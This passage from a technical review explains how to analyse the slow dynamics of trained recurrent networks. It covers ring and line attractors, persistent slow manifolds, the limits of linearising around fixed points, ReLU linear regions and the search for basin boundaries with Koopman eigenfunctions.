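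Continuous attractors in larger models break in similar ways. Ságodi and colleagues tested a six-neuron version of a ring attractor model of how flies keep track of their heading. Random changes to the weights left between 2 and 12 separate fixed points on the ring. Over a range of magnitudes, the number of fixed points depended on the direction of the weight change, not its magnitude.

Some networks have continuous attractors that survive changes to their weights. In *Emergence of memory manifolds*, Can and Krishnamurthy (2021) study networks with random connections in which each unit has a gate that controls how fast it can change. When the gates are either fully open or fully shut, about half the units are frozen at any moment. The frozen units act as a constant input to the others, and for a wide range of gains this input makes the others settle. They would also settle if the frozen units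 held slightly different values, so the resting states form a continuous set with as many dimensions as there are frozen units.

No weight needs fine-tuning here, but the gates have to shut completely. A gate that stays open by 0.0001 lets its unit drift with a time constant of about 10,000 time units. The gates in LSTMs and GRUs never shut completely, so at best they would give a very slow drift.

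### What a small change leaves behind

The slow line in the two-unit network remains after its fixed points disappear, and Neil Fenichel's persistent manifold theorem explains why. The theorem applies to a smooth continuous-time system with a connected, bounded continuous attractor. Nearby states must approach the attractor at rates that stay above some positive minimum along its whole length. Any small enough smooth change to the equations then leaves a curve or surface with the same overall shape, close to the original. It still attracts nearby states, and a state on it can leave only at an edge. But the state can now drift along it, at a speed roughly proportional to the size of the change.

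The theorem does not give a figure for "small enough". It also assumes smooth equations, but the two-unit network's equations have kinks where a unit switches off. Ságodi and colleagues note that such networks must meet extra conditions, and this one does.

The theorem implies that a perturbed ring attractor either has no fixed points and becomes a cycle, or has equal numbers of stable points and saddles alternating around the ring. This excludes networks exactly at a bifurcation. The theorem may also explain why the slow surface in Sussillo and Barak's averaging network stayed in roughly the same place when they added noise to the weights.

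Ságodi and colleagues derive a limit on memory error by applying the earlier drift formula to every starting point on the slow curve or surface:

average error after time t ≤ t × (largest speed anywhere on it)

The limit holds for the whole run because a state on the curve can't leave it for a faster region.

For both w = 0.99 and w = 1.01, the upper limit on the error at time 10 is about 0.07, and the true average error is about 0.034. At time 1,000 the limit is about 7, which is uninformative because the line is only 1.4 units long. The true average error approaches 0.35 in both networks, but this doesn't reflect an important difference between them. The final state still shows which half of the line the network started in when w = 1.01, but shows nothing about the starting point when w = 0.99.

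Ságodi and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. If an attracting slow curve has a largest speed of v, it can be turned into a true continuous attractor by a change to the equations, no larger than v, that cancels the flow along the curve. The largest speed is therefore a reasonable measure of how far a network is from having a continuous attractor. But the cancelling change can be any function of the state, and there may be no set of weights that produces it, so a small distance doesn't mean that more training would have found the attractor.

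### Rings in trained networks

The persistent manifold theorem assumes a continuous attractor, so it cannot show that training leads to anything near one. To test this, Ságodi and colleagues trained networks on two tasks that require remembering an angle. In the angular velocity task, the network receives a turning speed at each of 256 steps and must keep reporting its heading. In the memory-guided saccade task, it receives an angle and must report it after a delay of 50 to 400 steps.

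The experiments used LSTMs, GRUs and ordinary recurrent networks with three different activation functions. There were ten networks for each setting, with 64, 128 or 256 units each, except the LSTMs, which had half as many to keep the number of parameters similar. Training added noise to the state, which favours solutions that pull the state back after a disturbance.

To find the slow curve, the team ran each trained network without noise from 1,024 initial states for 16 times the length of the task. They kept the states whose speed was less than a thousandth of the highest speed on their trajectory, then fitted a closed curve through a sample of them. They counted the places where the flow along the curve reversed direction as fixed points. Unlike minimising q, this method also finds the paths between the fixed points.

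Fitting a closed curve always produces a ring, so the fit alone is weak evidence that the network has one. The eigenvalues are better evidence. In the two example networks whose eigenvalues the team plots, the largest stayed near zero all the way round the ring, with a clear gap between it and the next largest. Long simulations also ended at the stable points the method had identified. The team left out networks with a normalised squared error above 1%, because the method did not work well on networks that had failed to learn the task.

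The most common solution was a ring of alternating stable points and saddles, and the number of points varied a lot between networks. A few networks had slow cycles instead. In one saccade network, stable cycles lay on a doughnut-shaped surface around a repelling ring, and the cycle the state was on encoded the angle. Movement around a cycle need not affect the output in such a network, so it can be fast, in which case a search for slow points will miss the memory.

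At 256 steps, the errors stayed within the limit set by the largest speed on the ring, measured at the output. Some networks with similar errors at 256 steps had very different errors in the long run. The average long-run error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points.

A state on the ring cannot pass a fixed point, so it ends up at the stable end of the gap it started in. With N evenly spaced fixed points, each gap is 360°/N wide and the average error is half the gap. Four stable points and four saddles therefore give an average error of 22.5°, and doubling both numbers halves the error. Uneven spacing increases the average error, because wide gaps contain more starting angles and also produce larger errors. On a slow cycle, the error eventually reaches 180°.

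### Divisive normalisation and flatter rings

The design of a network can affect how slow its ring is. Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, tested divisive normalisation, a process seen in many parts of the brain in which a neuron's input is divided by a measure of surrounding activity. Their network has an excitatory population R and an inhibitory population G:

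τ dR/dt = −R + (J f(R) + I)/(η + G)

G follows a weighted sum of the activity in R, so strong activity reduces the drive to R. The comparison networks were GRUs, LSTMs and a version that subtracts G instead of dividing by it. The tasks were similar to those of Ságodi and colleagues, with five training runs per setting.

In the saccade task, most of the divisive network's fixed points were "marginal", meaning that the largest eigenvalue was within 0.001 of 1 in magnitude. That corresponds to a time constant of at least about 1,000 steps, which is very slow for a task whose trials last 512 steps. But the fixed points on a ring of alternating stable points and saddles would also be labelled marginal if the flow along the ring were slow enough.

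The largest drift in the output ranged from about 0.001 per step in the worst networks to 0.0001 in the best. Over the longest delay of 400 steps, the total drift is therefore at most 0.4 (about 23° on a circle of radius 1) in the worst networks and 0.04 (about 2°) in the best. In the best networks, the difference from a true continuous attractor hardly matters for this task.

The GRUs and LSTMs failed to learn the saccade task, so Gu and colleagues could compare rings only on the angular velocity task. There, the GRUs and LSTMs mostly had alternating stable points and saddles, while the divisive network often had more saddles than stable points.

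That imbalance needs an explanation, because reversals of flow around a ring must alternate between attracting and repelling. Some of the attracting points may have counted as marginal instead of stable. Others may attract along the ring but repel in another direction, which would make them saddles. Some of the points may not be fixed points, since the method takes them from a sample of 256 angles. Refining each one in 64-bit arithmetic would help settle this.

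Gu and colleagues report that about 90% of the divisive networks formed a reliable ring, compared with fewer than half of the GRUs and LSTMs. Their standard was lenient because slow states had to cover only a quarter of the angles.

On the angular velocity task, the subtractive network's ring had many more stable points than the divisive network's, yet its test error was similar or slightly lower. In much longer runs, noise made the divisive network's memory wander around its flat ring, while the subtractive network's stable points limited its error. A flatter ring can therefore be worse for long-term memory, because nothing on it corrects the effects of noise.

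### The line attractor for decisions in context

Mante and colleagues (2013) used a line attractor to explain how a network can respond to one kind of evidence and ignore another. Their task came from an experiment in which monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of a dot pattern, depending on a cue. As in the decision network described earlier, a context signal selects one of two sensory inputs, and the output should settle at +1 or −1 to match that input's sign.

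As Marraffa and colleagues describe the 2013 account, slow points form a line that attracts the state while the sensory inputs are off. When the inputs come on, they push the state away from the line. The direction and size of the push determine which of two stable points, one for each choice, the state reaches.

Marraffa and colleagues, including Valerio Mante, reanalysed a 100-unit network trained on this task. With the sensory inputs off, they found a stable fixed point near the network's starting state, with much slower dynamics along one direction than along the others. They conclude that the apparent line attractor is the slowest curve leading into this point. States reach the curve quickly and then move slowly along it, so it looks like a line of fixed points.

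The curve is an example of a spectral submanifold. In a linear system, a state that starts along an eigenvector stays on that line. A spectral submanifold is the nonlinear counterpart. It is a curve or surface that touches the chosen eigenvectors at a fixed point and that trajectories never leave. Take the system

dx/dt = −0.3x
dy/dt = −y + x²

The linear approximation at the origin has a slow direction along y = 0, but the x² term pushes states off that line. States that start on the curve y = 2.5x² stay on it. The distance from this curve, y − 2.5x², shrinks with a time constant of 1, while movement along the curve has a time constant of about 3.3. Once a state is close to the curve, the equation for x alone describes its motion.

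Many other curves are also tangent to the slow direction at the origin, and trajectories that start on them stay on them, but the spectral submanifold is the smoothest there. For it to be unique, the eigenvalues must satisfy a further condition. In this example, the faster rate must not be a whole-number multiple of the slower one.

The curve can extend well beyond the region where the linear approximation works. It can also pass through several fixed points, so a model of motion along the curve can include the transitions that a single linearisation misses.

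Marraffa and colleagues built their model from simulations. They found a fixed point and its slow direction, ran the full network from many states and fitted a polynomial curve to the trajectories. They then fitted a second polynomial for the speed along the curve, which reduced 100 equations to one. With the sensory inputs on, the trajectories were on average about 0.007 from the curve, the model's average trajectory error on test runs was about 0.03, and the model reproduced the full network's fixed points on the curve. With the inputs off, the average distance and the average trajectory error were both about 0.05.

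When the sensory inputs are on, the curve contains an unstable point between the two choices, and a state on either side of it goes to the choice on that side. The selected input moves the unstable point along the curve so that the starting state falls on the correct side. An attracting slow curve remains throughout this input's range, even though the other fixed points change as described earlier.

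Marraffa and colleagues conclude that the input's direction along the curve doesn't by itself determine the network's choice. At one input value, the input's projection onto the curve pointed towards the wrong choice, but the network still chose correctly.

That conclusion depends on the type of projection. The earlier Jacobian with rows (0, 5) and (0, −1) has the slow direction (1, 0). A brief push of (−1, 1) has a component of −1 along that direction, so it seems to point the wrong way. But as the second unit decays, it adds 5 to the first, and the state ends up 4 units in the positive direction. If Marraffa and colleagues used a perpendicular projection, as their formula for the slow coordinate suggests, an input could seem to point the wrong way and still push the network towards the correct choice.

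Much of the 2013 account still holds. The network has a one-dimensional attracting curve, its state moves along this curve to one of two stable points, and context determines which input matters. The main claim in doubt is that the network can hold partial evidence at any position along the curve.

The reanalysis doesn't settle that claim, because a network can still hold evidence for a whole trial along a curve that leads to a stable point. If the slow direction's time constant is ten times the length of the trial, about 90% of a small displacement remains at the end. The task also gives the network nothing to remember before the sensory inputs arrive, since the target output is constant until then. A more direct test would switch the inputs off halfway through a decision and measure how much of the accumulated evidence remains, and for how long.

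Marraffa and colleagues also reanalysed a reported ring attractor in a 256-unit network that remembers an angle. They found a stable point and an unstable point joined by two paths that together form a ring. Nearly every state on such a ring drifts to the same stable point, so the network should eventually lose the angle. It can still do the task if the state moves only a little during the delay.

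### Whether the number of fixed points matters

These results support two views of how such networks work. One is that the exact fixed points and their stability are the mechanism, so a ring with four stable points stores one of four values. The other is that the slow curve is the mechanism over the length of the task, and the number of fixed points on it is incidental.

For short memory tasks, the evidence supports describing a network by its slow curve rather than its fixed points. Ságodi and colleagues found networks that performed equally well over 256 steps with different numbers of fixed points. In the two-unit example, changing the weights by 2% turns one attractor into two, with almost no effect on the network's behaviour over 10 time units. Because the number of fixed points can vary this much without affecting performance, it is a poor explanation of performance. The slow curve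 also allows comparisons between networks whose fixed points don't match.

In the decision network, by contrast, the position of an unstable point affects the outcome of each trial. If the point were slightly further along the curve, some trials would end in the other choice. The flow created by the fixed points matters only if it moves the state far enough during the task to change the output.

The slow curve predicts better than the fixed points how accurate the memory will be at the end of a normal trial and whether it will survive a small change in the weights. The fixed points are needed to predict what remains of the memory after a much longer delay and where the boundary between two decisions lies. They can also predict the pattern of small errors within a normal trial, because remembered values drift towards the stable points even when the drift is too small to affect the score.

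### Tests that separate the cases

The most direct test is to start the network from many states along the curve, keep the input constant, remove the noise and run it for much longer than the task. A plot of final position against starting position will look different for a continuous attractor than for a slow drift.

| System | Final position against starting position | Flow along the curve |
|---|---|---|
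| Continuous attractor | Diagonal line | Zero, apart from rounding error |
| Several attractors separated by saddles | Staircase | Reverses at each fixed point |
| One attractor | Flat line | Towards the attractor from both sides |
| Slow cycle | Rising line whose offset grows with time | Same direction everywhere |

The run has to be long enough for the slowest movement to show. A run of 4,096 steps is 16 times the length of a 256-step task, but a displacement with a time constant of 10,000 steps would still be 66% of its original size at the end. A plot of final against initial position would then look much closer to a diagonal line than to a flat one. It is better to measure the speed along the curve and choose a run long enough for a typical state to travel the curve's whole length. Repeating the run with the usual noise shows whether the stable points attract strongly enough to hold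 the state in place.

Measuring the flow along the curve takes less computation. The analyst calculates the velocity at closely spaced points and looks for sign changes in the component along the curve. If the component off the curve is not small, the state does not follow the fitted curve. On a ring, the number of attracting sign changes must equal the number of repelling ones.

On a true continuous attractor, the computed flow consists only of rounding error. Its sign can change from one point to the next, and an analyst could mistake these reversals for dozens of isolated fixed points. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic reduces rounding error by a factor of about 500 million but leaves a real flow almost unchanged.

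The analyst should also compare the eigenvalues for directions along the curve with those for directions off it, to check whether there is a distinct slow curve. In the two-unit network with w = 0.99, states approach the line about 200 times faster than they move along it. If a network's slowest decay rates were instead 0.010, 0.012 and 0.015, its slow states would spread out in three dimensions, and any line drawn through them would be arbitrary. A large gap does not distinguish the four systems, since the networks with w = 1 and w = 1.01 have one too.

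The gap must exist at every point along the curve, so the narrowest gap matters more than the average. In the GRUs and LSTMs that Gu and colleagues trained on the angular velocity task, the eigenvalues were spread out with no clear gap, so the persistent manifold theorem does not guarantee that the rings in those networks would survive a small change in the weights.

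## Measuring how far the linear description holds

The eigenvalues used to distinguish a slow curve from its surroundings come from linear approximations, each of which holds only over a limited distance. An eigenvalue of −0.01 gives a time constant of 100, but the state decays at that rate only while the linear term outweighs the other terms. In a smooth network, the distance over which the approximation holds is often shortest in the slowest directions.

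### The range along one mode

The first of Sussillo and Barak's two inequalities requires the linear term to exceed the leftover speed at the point, and the second requires it to exceed the quadratic term. Along a single mode, both reduce to simple algebra. If the mode has rate λ and the size of its second derivative is c, the terms have sizes |F|, |λδ| and ½cδ². The linear term is the largest of the three when

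|F|/|λ| < |δ| < 2|λ|/c

This interval is empty unless |F| is below 2λ²/c, which means that q must be below 2λ⁴/c². With c = 1, the limits are:

| Rate λ | Time constant | Range ends at | q must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

For a given curvature, if a mode is ten times slower, the linear description holds over a tenth of the distance and the speed threshold must be 10,000 times lower. The common threshold of 10⁻⁸ is just low enough for a time constant of 100, but it is 5,000 times too high for a time constant of 1,000.

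Even inside the interval, the linear term can have the opposite sign to the state's actual velocity, because the inequalities compare it with each of the other terms separately. Suppose c = 1, λ = 0.01 and the leftover speed is 0.0001, so q is 5 × 10⁻⁹. The interval then covers displacements between 0.01 and 0.02 in size. At a displacement of −0.014, the linear term is −0.00014, the constant is +0.0001 and the quadratic term is +0.000098. The linear term is the largest, but the other two add up to +0.000198, so the state moves in the positive direction.

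A stricter condition would require the linear term to outweigh everything else combined. In one dimension, if it does so at both +d and −d, F has opposite signs at those two states and must be zero somewhere between them. Similarly, in a network of any size, if the linear term outweighs the rest combined in every direction at some distance d, there is a fixed point within d. A slow point with no fixed point nearby therefore cannot meet the stricter condition in every direction.

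This goes some way towards settling the earlier disagreement about whether linearisation works at slow points. At an exact ghost in a smooth network, the linear term is zero along one direction, so the first inequality fails there at every displacement. What does work is an approximation that keeps the leftover speed:

dδ/dt ≈ F′(x\*)δ + F(x\*)

Sussillo and Barak use this form at slow points, even though the constant was negligible in their networks.

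When the linear description includes the constant term, its main error comes from the omitted quadratic term. At the two-dimensional ghost with a = 0.3, the drift along the diagonal is about 0.21, and the quadratic term grows to the same size at a distance of 0.65 units from the ghost. With a = 0.003, the drift is 100 times smaller and the quadratic term matches it at 0.065 units.

### Why the quadratic term is not enough

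The one-unit network, dx/dt = −x + w tanh(x), shows how the second inequality can miss an error. The second derivative of tanh is zero at the origin, so the inequality holds there at any displacement, however large. The first correction is cubic, and the linear term exceeds it when

|x| < √(3(w − 1)/w)

The range ends at about 0.17 for w = 1.01 and at 1 for w = 1.5, but the approximation stops being useful well before these points. At x = 1 with w = 1.5, the linear formula gives 3.5 times the real speed. At x = 0.17 with w = 1.01, it gives 26 times the real speed, because the real speed falls to zero at a fixed point just beyond. Requiring the cubic term to be at most 10% of the linear one shrinks the ranges to about 0.054 for w = 1.01 and 0.32 for w = 1.5.

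The inequality also overestimates the range at the outer fixed point. For w = 1.5, the slope at +1.29 is −0.61 and the second derivative is −0.68, so the inequality gives a range of 1.8 units on either side. This range includes the unstable fixed point at 0, where the linear formula predicts a speed of 0.78 but the real speed is zero.

It is safer to measure the whole error than to estimate it from one term. The error in the velocity at displacement δ is

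|F(x\* + δ) − F(x\*) − F′(x\*)δ|

which takes one extra evaluation of the network.

The analyst should separate the part of this error along the slow mode from the part off it. In the earlier system dx/dt = −0.3x, dy/dt = −y + x², the quadratic term overtakes the linear one at x = 0.3, but it affects only y. The equation for x is exactly linear at every distance, so a linear description would give the right rate of forgetting. It would give the wrong positions because the curve of slow states bends away from a straight line in y.

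### Replacing the network with linear systems

A more demanding test is to run the linear systems in place of the network. The one-unit network with w = 1.5 has three fixed points, each with its own linear system, and at each moment the system for the nearest fixed point sets the velocity. This replacement always ends at the correct stable point, so it predicts well which value the network stores. It predicts timing less well, taking 7.0 time units to go from 0.1 to 1.2, compared with 8.3 for the full network. The error in speed is larger halfway between the fixed points at 0 and +1.29, where the network's speed is 0.21 and the two neighbouring linear systems give 0.32 and 0.39.

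Sussillo and Barak ran this kind of test on their moving-average network, using 2,000 points from its slow surface. For each point, they gave the full network a one-second pulse of random size, then ran both the full network and the linear replacement from the resulting state for 20 seconds. At every time step, the replacement moved the state according to the Jacobian and leftover speed of the nearest slow point. Linear decoders then read the two stored values from each version.

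The mean squared difference between the versions was 0.0067 for the new pulse and 0.074 for the previous one, which the network has to move from the "latest" position in its memory to the "one before". The typical errors were therefore about 0.08 and 0.27. Pulses are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so their variance is one third. The replacement failed to reproduce about 2% of the variance for the new pulse and, if the older values had the same spread, about 22% for the previous one.

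If the two errors are independent, averaging the values would give the replacement's output a mean squared error of about 0.02, compared with 10⁻⁷ for the trained network. The linear systems therefore capture the outline of the computation but lose most of its precision.

The larger error implies that the linear systems describe the transfer of the older value only roughly. The state may start too far from the surface after the pulse, or the 2,000 points may be too widely spaced. Starting the comparison a few seconds later would help to distinguish these explanations, because the state would be close to the surface by then. The small error for the new pulse is weaker evidence of the linear systems' accuracy than it seems, because the full network had already written that value into the state before they took over.

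The earlier check on the sine-wave generator, that the linear term is at least twice the quadratic term, is less strict. It still allows the quadratic term to change the velocity by up to half as much as the linear term, so the close match between eigenvalues and output frequencies is stronger evidence for the linear description of that network.

### Errors over one step and over a whole trial

Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured the linear approximation's error one word at a time in a sentiment LSTM. At each step they took the network's true state, found the nearest fixed point and used the linearisation around it to predict the next state. The error was around 10% of the norm of the true next state.

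That figure depends heavily on what the error is divided by. If a state has length 10 and moves by 1 at each word, a prediction that nothing changes also has an error of about 10%. Dividing the error by the distance the state moved would show how much of the movement the linear system explains. The choice matters especially for networks with slow dynamics, because their states move little compared with their length.

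Small errors at each step also accumulate. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran the linearised network for many steps, its trajectory diverged from the LSTM's and it classified reviews much less accurately. A linear model they trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so they concluded that the linearised network lost accuracy because of approximation errors, not because linear models can't do the task.

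Slow modes make this accumulation worse, because they preserve errors as well as information. Suppose the linear system makes the same small error e at each of the 175 words in an average review. In a mode with a time constant of 10 words, old errors fade and the total levels off at about 10.5e. In a mode with a time constant of 1,000 words, even errors from the start of the review mostly persist to the end, and the total reaches about 160e.

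The same reasoning gives a limit on displacement for a whole trial. Along a direction that neither grows nor decays, a velocity error of ½cδ² shifts the state by ½cδ²T in time T. To keep the shift below D, the displacement from the expansion point must stay below

√(2D/(cT))

With c = 1, T = 100 and D = 0.05, that distance is about 0.03. An approximation can be accurate for each step at much larger distances and still fail over the whole trial.

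Some questions need only one step. Modifier words such as "not" change the effect of the word that follows. To study them, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* linearises at the actual state after the modifier, h_mod, which is generally away from any fixed point. It expands only in the next input x:

h_next − F(h_mod, 0) ≈ J_inp x

The function F returns the next state, and J_inp is its matrix of derivatives with respect to the input. The linearisation uses the exact state, so the only error comes from the size of the input. It works well for showing how "not" alters the network's response to "good", but it doesn't describe what happens to that response over later words.

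Another option is to recompute the Jacobian as the state moves. *A Control-Theoretic Approximation to Predictive Coding Dynamics* (2026) does this for predictive coding, a method in which the activities of a layered network settle step by step until they agree with one another. In a six-layer tanh network, an approximation using only the initial Jacobian settled at the wrong activities. Recomputing the Jacobian reduced the error, as long as the state did not move too far between recomputations. For the perturbation tested, the state could move for about 25 steps before the error became significant.

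The network in that study was not a recurrent network trained on a task, but the same test is easy to apply to one. An analyst can recompute the Jacobian every k steps and find the largest k that keeps the error acceptable. This measures how quickly the dynamics change along a trajectory. It doesn't show that linear systems at the fixed points would be adequate, because each Jacobian is computed at the network's current state, which may not be near a fixed point.

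### Training the network with a linear partner

Smith and colleagues built the approximation into training. Their Jacobian switching linear dynamical system runs alongside the recurrent network and has a state of its own, a. A small additional network looks at this state and proposes an expansion point e, which should be a fixed or slow point of the recurrent network. The linear partner then takes one step:

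a(t) = e + J_rec(a(t−1) − e) + J_inp(u(t) − u\*)

J_rec and J_inp are the recurrent network's derivatives with respect to its state and input, calculated at e and a reference input u\*. The partner has no separate weights for its dynamics, so a change to the recurrent network changes both.

Training minimises four quantities together:

- the recurrent network's error on the task
- the partner's error on the task
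- the squared distance that the recurrent network would move from e in one step at the reference input
- the squared distance between the two networks' states

In their two synthetic tasks, Smith and colleagues weighted the third quantity by 100 and the fourth by 10, compared with 1 to 3 for the task errors. The heavy weight on the third keeps the expansion points close to real fixed or slow points.

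The partner removes the need to guess which fixed point to use. Its error over whole trials was also lower than the error of standard linearisation over single steps, both in a three-bit memory task and in a task that required adding up one of two noisy inputs. Smith and colleagues repeated each comparison with ten random initialisations.

The two methods approximated different networks, which weakens the comparison. Standard linearisation approximated an ordinary trained network, while the partner approximated one that training had pushed towards linear behaviour. Applying standard linearisation to the jointly trained network would show how much of the improvement came from better expansion points and how much from a network that was easier to approximate.

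In the three-bit task, joint training changed the network's fixed points. An ordinary network had stable points for the eight stored values and saddles between them. Joint training produced eight marginally stable points, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1, and more marginal points where the saddles had been. The same change occurred when Smith and colleagues started joint training from the ordinary network's trained weights.

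The two networks store bits in different ways. In the ordinary network, the stable points pull the state back after a small disturbance. In the jointly trained network, the state stays in place mainly because nothing moves it. An input that would flip a bit pushes the state along the slow modes, but an input that repeats the stored value has almost no effect on them. A mode with an eigenvalue of 0.975 has a time constant of about 40 steps, longer than the 25-step trials, so a disturbance along it could last for most of a trial.

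An explanation of the jointly trained network would therefore be wrong for the ordinary one. Smith and colleagues see the change as a possible benefit, since a network that switching linear systems describe well may be easier to understand and perhaps more robust. That is a good reason to use the method when designing a new network, but it doesn't help someone who needs to explain an existing one.

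Joint training doesn't always cause this change. In the task of adding up noisy inputs, it left the fixed points much as they were, with a largest eigenvalue of 1 in both versions. The team also saw little change in a model of a monkey's brain activity during reaching movements, where one linear system was enough because the partner used the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every step of every trial.

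It is essential to compare the fixed points before and after joint training. For an existing network, it would be safer to freeze its weights and train only the small network that proposes expansion points, so that the network under study does not change. A large remaining error would then be evidence against either the linear description or the choice of points.

### Exact regions in ReLU networks

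A ReLU network is exactly linear within each region, so the linear description holds along a given direction until the nearest switching boundary, where a unit turns on or off.

A slow mode has a short range only if the network is appreciably curved along it. In the two-unit network with a line of slow states, the slow mode has a rate of −0.01 when the weight between the units is −0.99. With a curvature of 1, the formula for smooth networks would give a range of 0.02. But the curvature is zero while both units are active, so the linear description is exact up to a distance of about 0.72 in each direction, which covers the whole line.

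Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, designed a network that makes these regions easier to study. Only P of its M units use ReLU, and the rest are linear:

z(t+1) = Az(t) + WΦ(z(t)) + h

Φ applies the ReLU function to P of the network's M units and leaves the others unchanged. The network therefore has 2ᴾ regions instead of 2ᴹ, so ten ReLU units give 1,024 regions however many linear units there are. Brenner and colleagues found that trained networks occupied only a few of these regions.

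The boundaries lie where a ReLU unit's activity is zero. The distance from a fixed point to the nearest boundary is therefore the smallest absolute activity of any ReLU unit at that point. If those activities are 0.8, −0.3 and 0.05, the linear description is guaranteed to hold for displacements of up to 0.05.

That guaranteed distance can be very short in a large network. If 100 ReLU activities are drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, the one closest to zero is about 0.01 away from it on average. But crossing a boundary causes little error at first. The old linear system's error in the next state is the distance past the boundary multiplied by the norm of the outgoing weight vector of the unit whose boundary was crossed. If that norm is 2, a state 0.01 past the boundary gives an error of 0.02. The approximation is no longer exact beyond the nearest boundary, but it may remain useful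 well past it.

Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, examined how often the state of a ReLU network crosses more than one boundary between linear regions in one time step. In 30 networks with ten ReLU units each, trained to reproduce a chaotic system, 7,024 of 7,233 changes of region (97.1%) switched only one unit. Each of those changes alters one column of the matrix that updates the state, so the matrices before and after it share most of their entries. The percentage depends on the time step, since a longer step lets the state cross several boundaries at once.

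Tamura and Tanaka also show that a region can contain at most one fixed point, unless its equations allow a continuous set of them. Separate stored values must therefore lie in separate regions, and no single linear system can describe a switch between them. The idealised three-bit memory with 27 fixed points would need at least 27 regions, and so at least five ReLU units, because four give only 16 regions. In their trained memory networks, input pulses moved the state from one stored value's region to another's through regions associated with saddles.

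The linear description is just as exact in regions that contain no fixed point. The reduced models of one of Tamura and Tanaka's chaotic systems had five regions with fixed points and one without, and linearising only at fixed points would give no description of the sixth. For a ReLU network it is better to use the linear system of whichever region the state is in.

In *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, Brenner and Koppe (2025) record the region at every step of a task as a string of binary digits, one for each ReLU unit. The string changes exactly when one linear system stops applying and another takes over, so it directly measures how long each linear description holds. They report mostly linear dynamics with a few nonlinear operations, such as gating. The networks they studied have few nonlinear units by design, so the result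 may not carry over to ordinary LSTMs or tanh networks.

Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* that the same limit applies to the eigenvectors at a fixed point. The eigenvectors describe the paths into and out of the point exactly within its own linear region, but the paths can bend once they cross into the next.

### Measuring the range in a trained network

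The analyst must first choose whether the state means the units' total inputs or their outputs after the nonlinearity. *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks* (2023) shows that the two choices give different matrices, WD and DW, where D is a diagonal matrix of the units' slopes. The trajectories agree when expressed in the same variable, but an analyst can draw different conclusions from the two matrices.

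Suppose two units excite each other with weights of 1, and their activation functions have slopes of 1 and 0.01 at the fixed point. The linearisation has eigenvalues of ±0.1 whether it is written in terms of the units' inputs or their outputs. However, the mode with eigenvalue 0.1 is ten times as large in the second unit as in the first when measured in inputs, and ten times as large in the first when measured in outputs. A displacement of 1 in the second unit's input corresponds to a displacement of only 0.01 in its output, so a linear range means little unless the analyst says which variable it refers to.

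The measurements then go as follows:

1. **Plot error against displacement in each slow direction.** Move away from each point in both directions along each slow mode, from very small displacements up to the largest that occur in the task. Use 64-bit arithmetic, and divide the velocity error by the size of the linear term. Record where the ratio first reaches 10%. In a smooth network, the undivided error should grow with the square of a small displacement, or with its cube where the quadratic term vanishes. If it grows in direct proportion from the start, the Jacobian is probably wrong.

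2. **Measure the error over one step.** Use states and inputs recorded during the task, and divide the error by the distance the state actually moved. Compare the result with a prediction that the state stays still. Recorded states are usually displaced along several modes at once, so this can reveal errors that the first measurement misses.

3. **Run the linear systems for longer.** Increase the run from one step to a whole trial and record when the error becomes too large for the claim at stake. Compare the outputs as well as the states. If the full network handles part of the trial, such as an input pulse, report that part separately.

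4. **Count the task states inside the range.** For each recorded state, check whether the linear system assigned to it predicts the velocity to within 10% of the linear term. Give separate figures for waiting periods, responses to input and transitions between stored values. In a memory task where the network spends 95% of its time waiting, 95% of states could be inside the range even if every transition falls outside it.

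## What fixed points leave out: basin boundaries, cycles and brief responses

Transitions between stored values often take the network's state outside the regions where linear approximations are accurate. An analyst can therefore have a complete and correct list of fixed points and still not know how large a perturbation would cause a transition. The list can also miss values that the network stores in a cycle, and brief changes that one input makes to how the network responds to the next.

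### Where the boundary runs

A separatrix is the boundary between the sets of states that end at different attractors. A saddle with one growing direction often lies on it, and the saddle's decaying eigenvectors give the direction of the separatrix at that point. Further away, the separatrix usually bends. Take the system

dx/dt = s − s³ + 2y²
dy/dt = −y

where s = x + y². It has stable points at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and a saddle at the origin. The equations imply that ds/dt = s − s³, so a state ends on the right if s is positive and on the left if s is negative. The separatrix is therefore the curve x = −y².

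The linear approximation at the saddle puts the boundary along the line x = 0 instead. The error is 0.01 at y = 0.1 but 1 at y = 1. The linear boundary assigns the state (−0.5, 1) to the left-hand attractor, although it goes to the right-hand one.

The bend also changes which direction needs the shortest push to cross the boundary. From (−1, 0), a push straight towards (1, 0) has to be longer than 1 to cross, but a push towards (−0.5, 0.71) crosses after a distance of 0.87.

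If a network has several attractors and the analyst wants to predict the effect of large pushes, the linear estimate of the basin boundary at the saddle needs checking. The analyst can start the network on both sides of the estimated boundary, at the distances that real inputs produce, and count the states that end at a different attractor from the one predicted. If there are many, the analyst can use bisection to find points on the true boundary. Each search starts with two states that end at different attractors. The analyst runs the network from their midpoint, keeps the half whose ends still lead to different attractors, and repeats. Twenty repetitions narrow the gap to about a millionth of its original length. However, each search finds only one point on the boundary, which is a 63-dimensional surface in a 64-unit network.

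### A function that is zero on the boundary

Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, describe the whole surface with a single function ψ of the state. Its value grows exponentially along every trajectory:

ψ(x(t)) = ψ(x(0))e^(λt), with λ > 0

This is the same as requiring ∇ψ · F = λψ at every state. A function with this property is a Koopman eigenfunction.

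In the simplest case, a state exactly on the separatrix settles at a saddle. F is zero at the saddle, so ψ must be zero there too. If ψ is continuous, it must approach zero as the state approaches the saddle. But ψ grows exponentially along a trajectory unless it starts at zero, so it must be zero all along the separatrix. Off the separatrix, ψ grows without limit as the state nears an attractor.

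The equation dx/dt = x − x³ has attractors at −1 and 1, and an exact solution with λ = 1:

ψ(x) = x/√|1 − x²|

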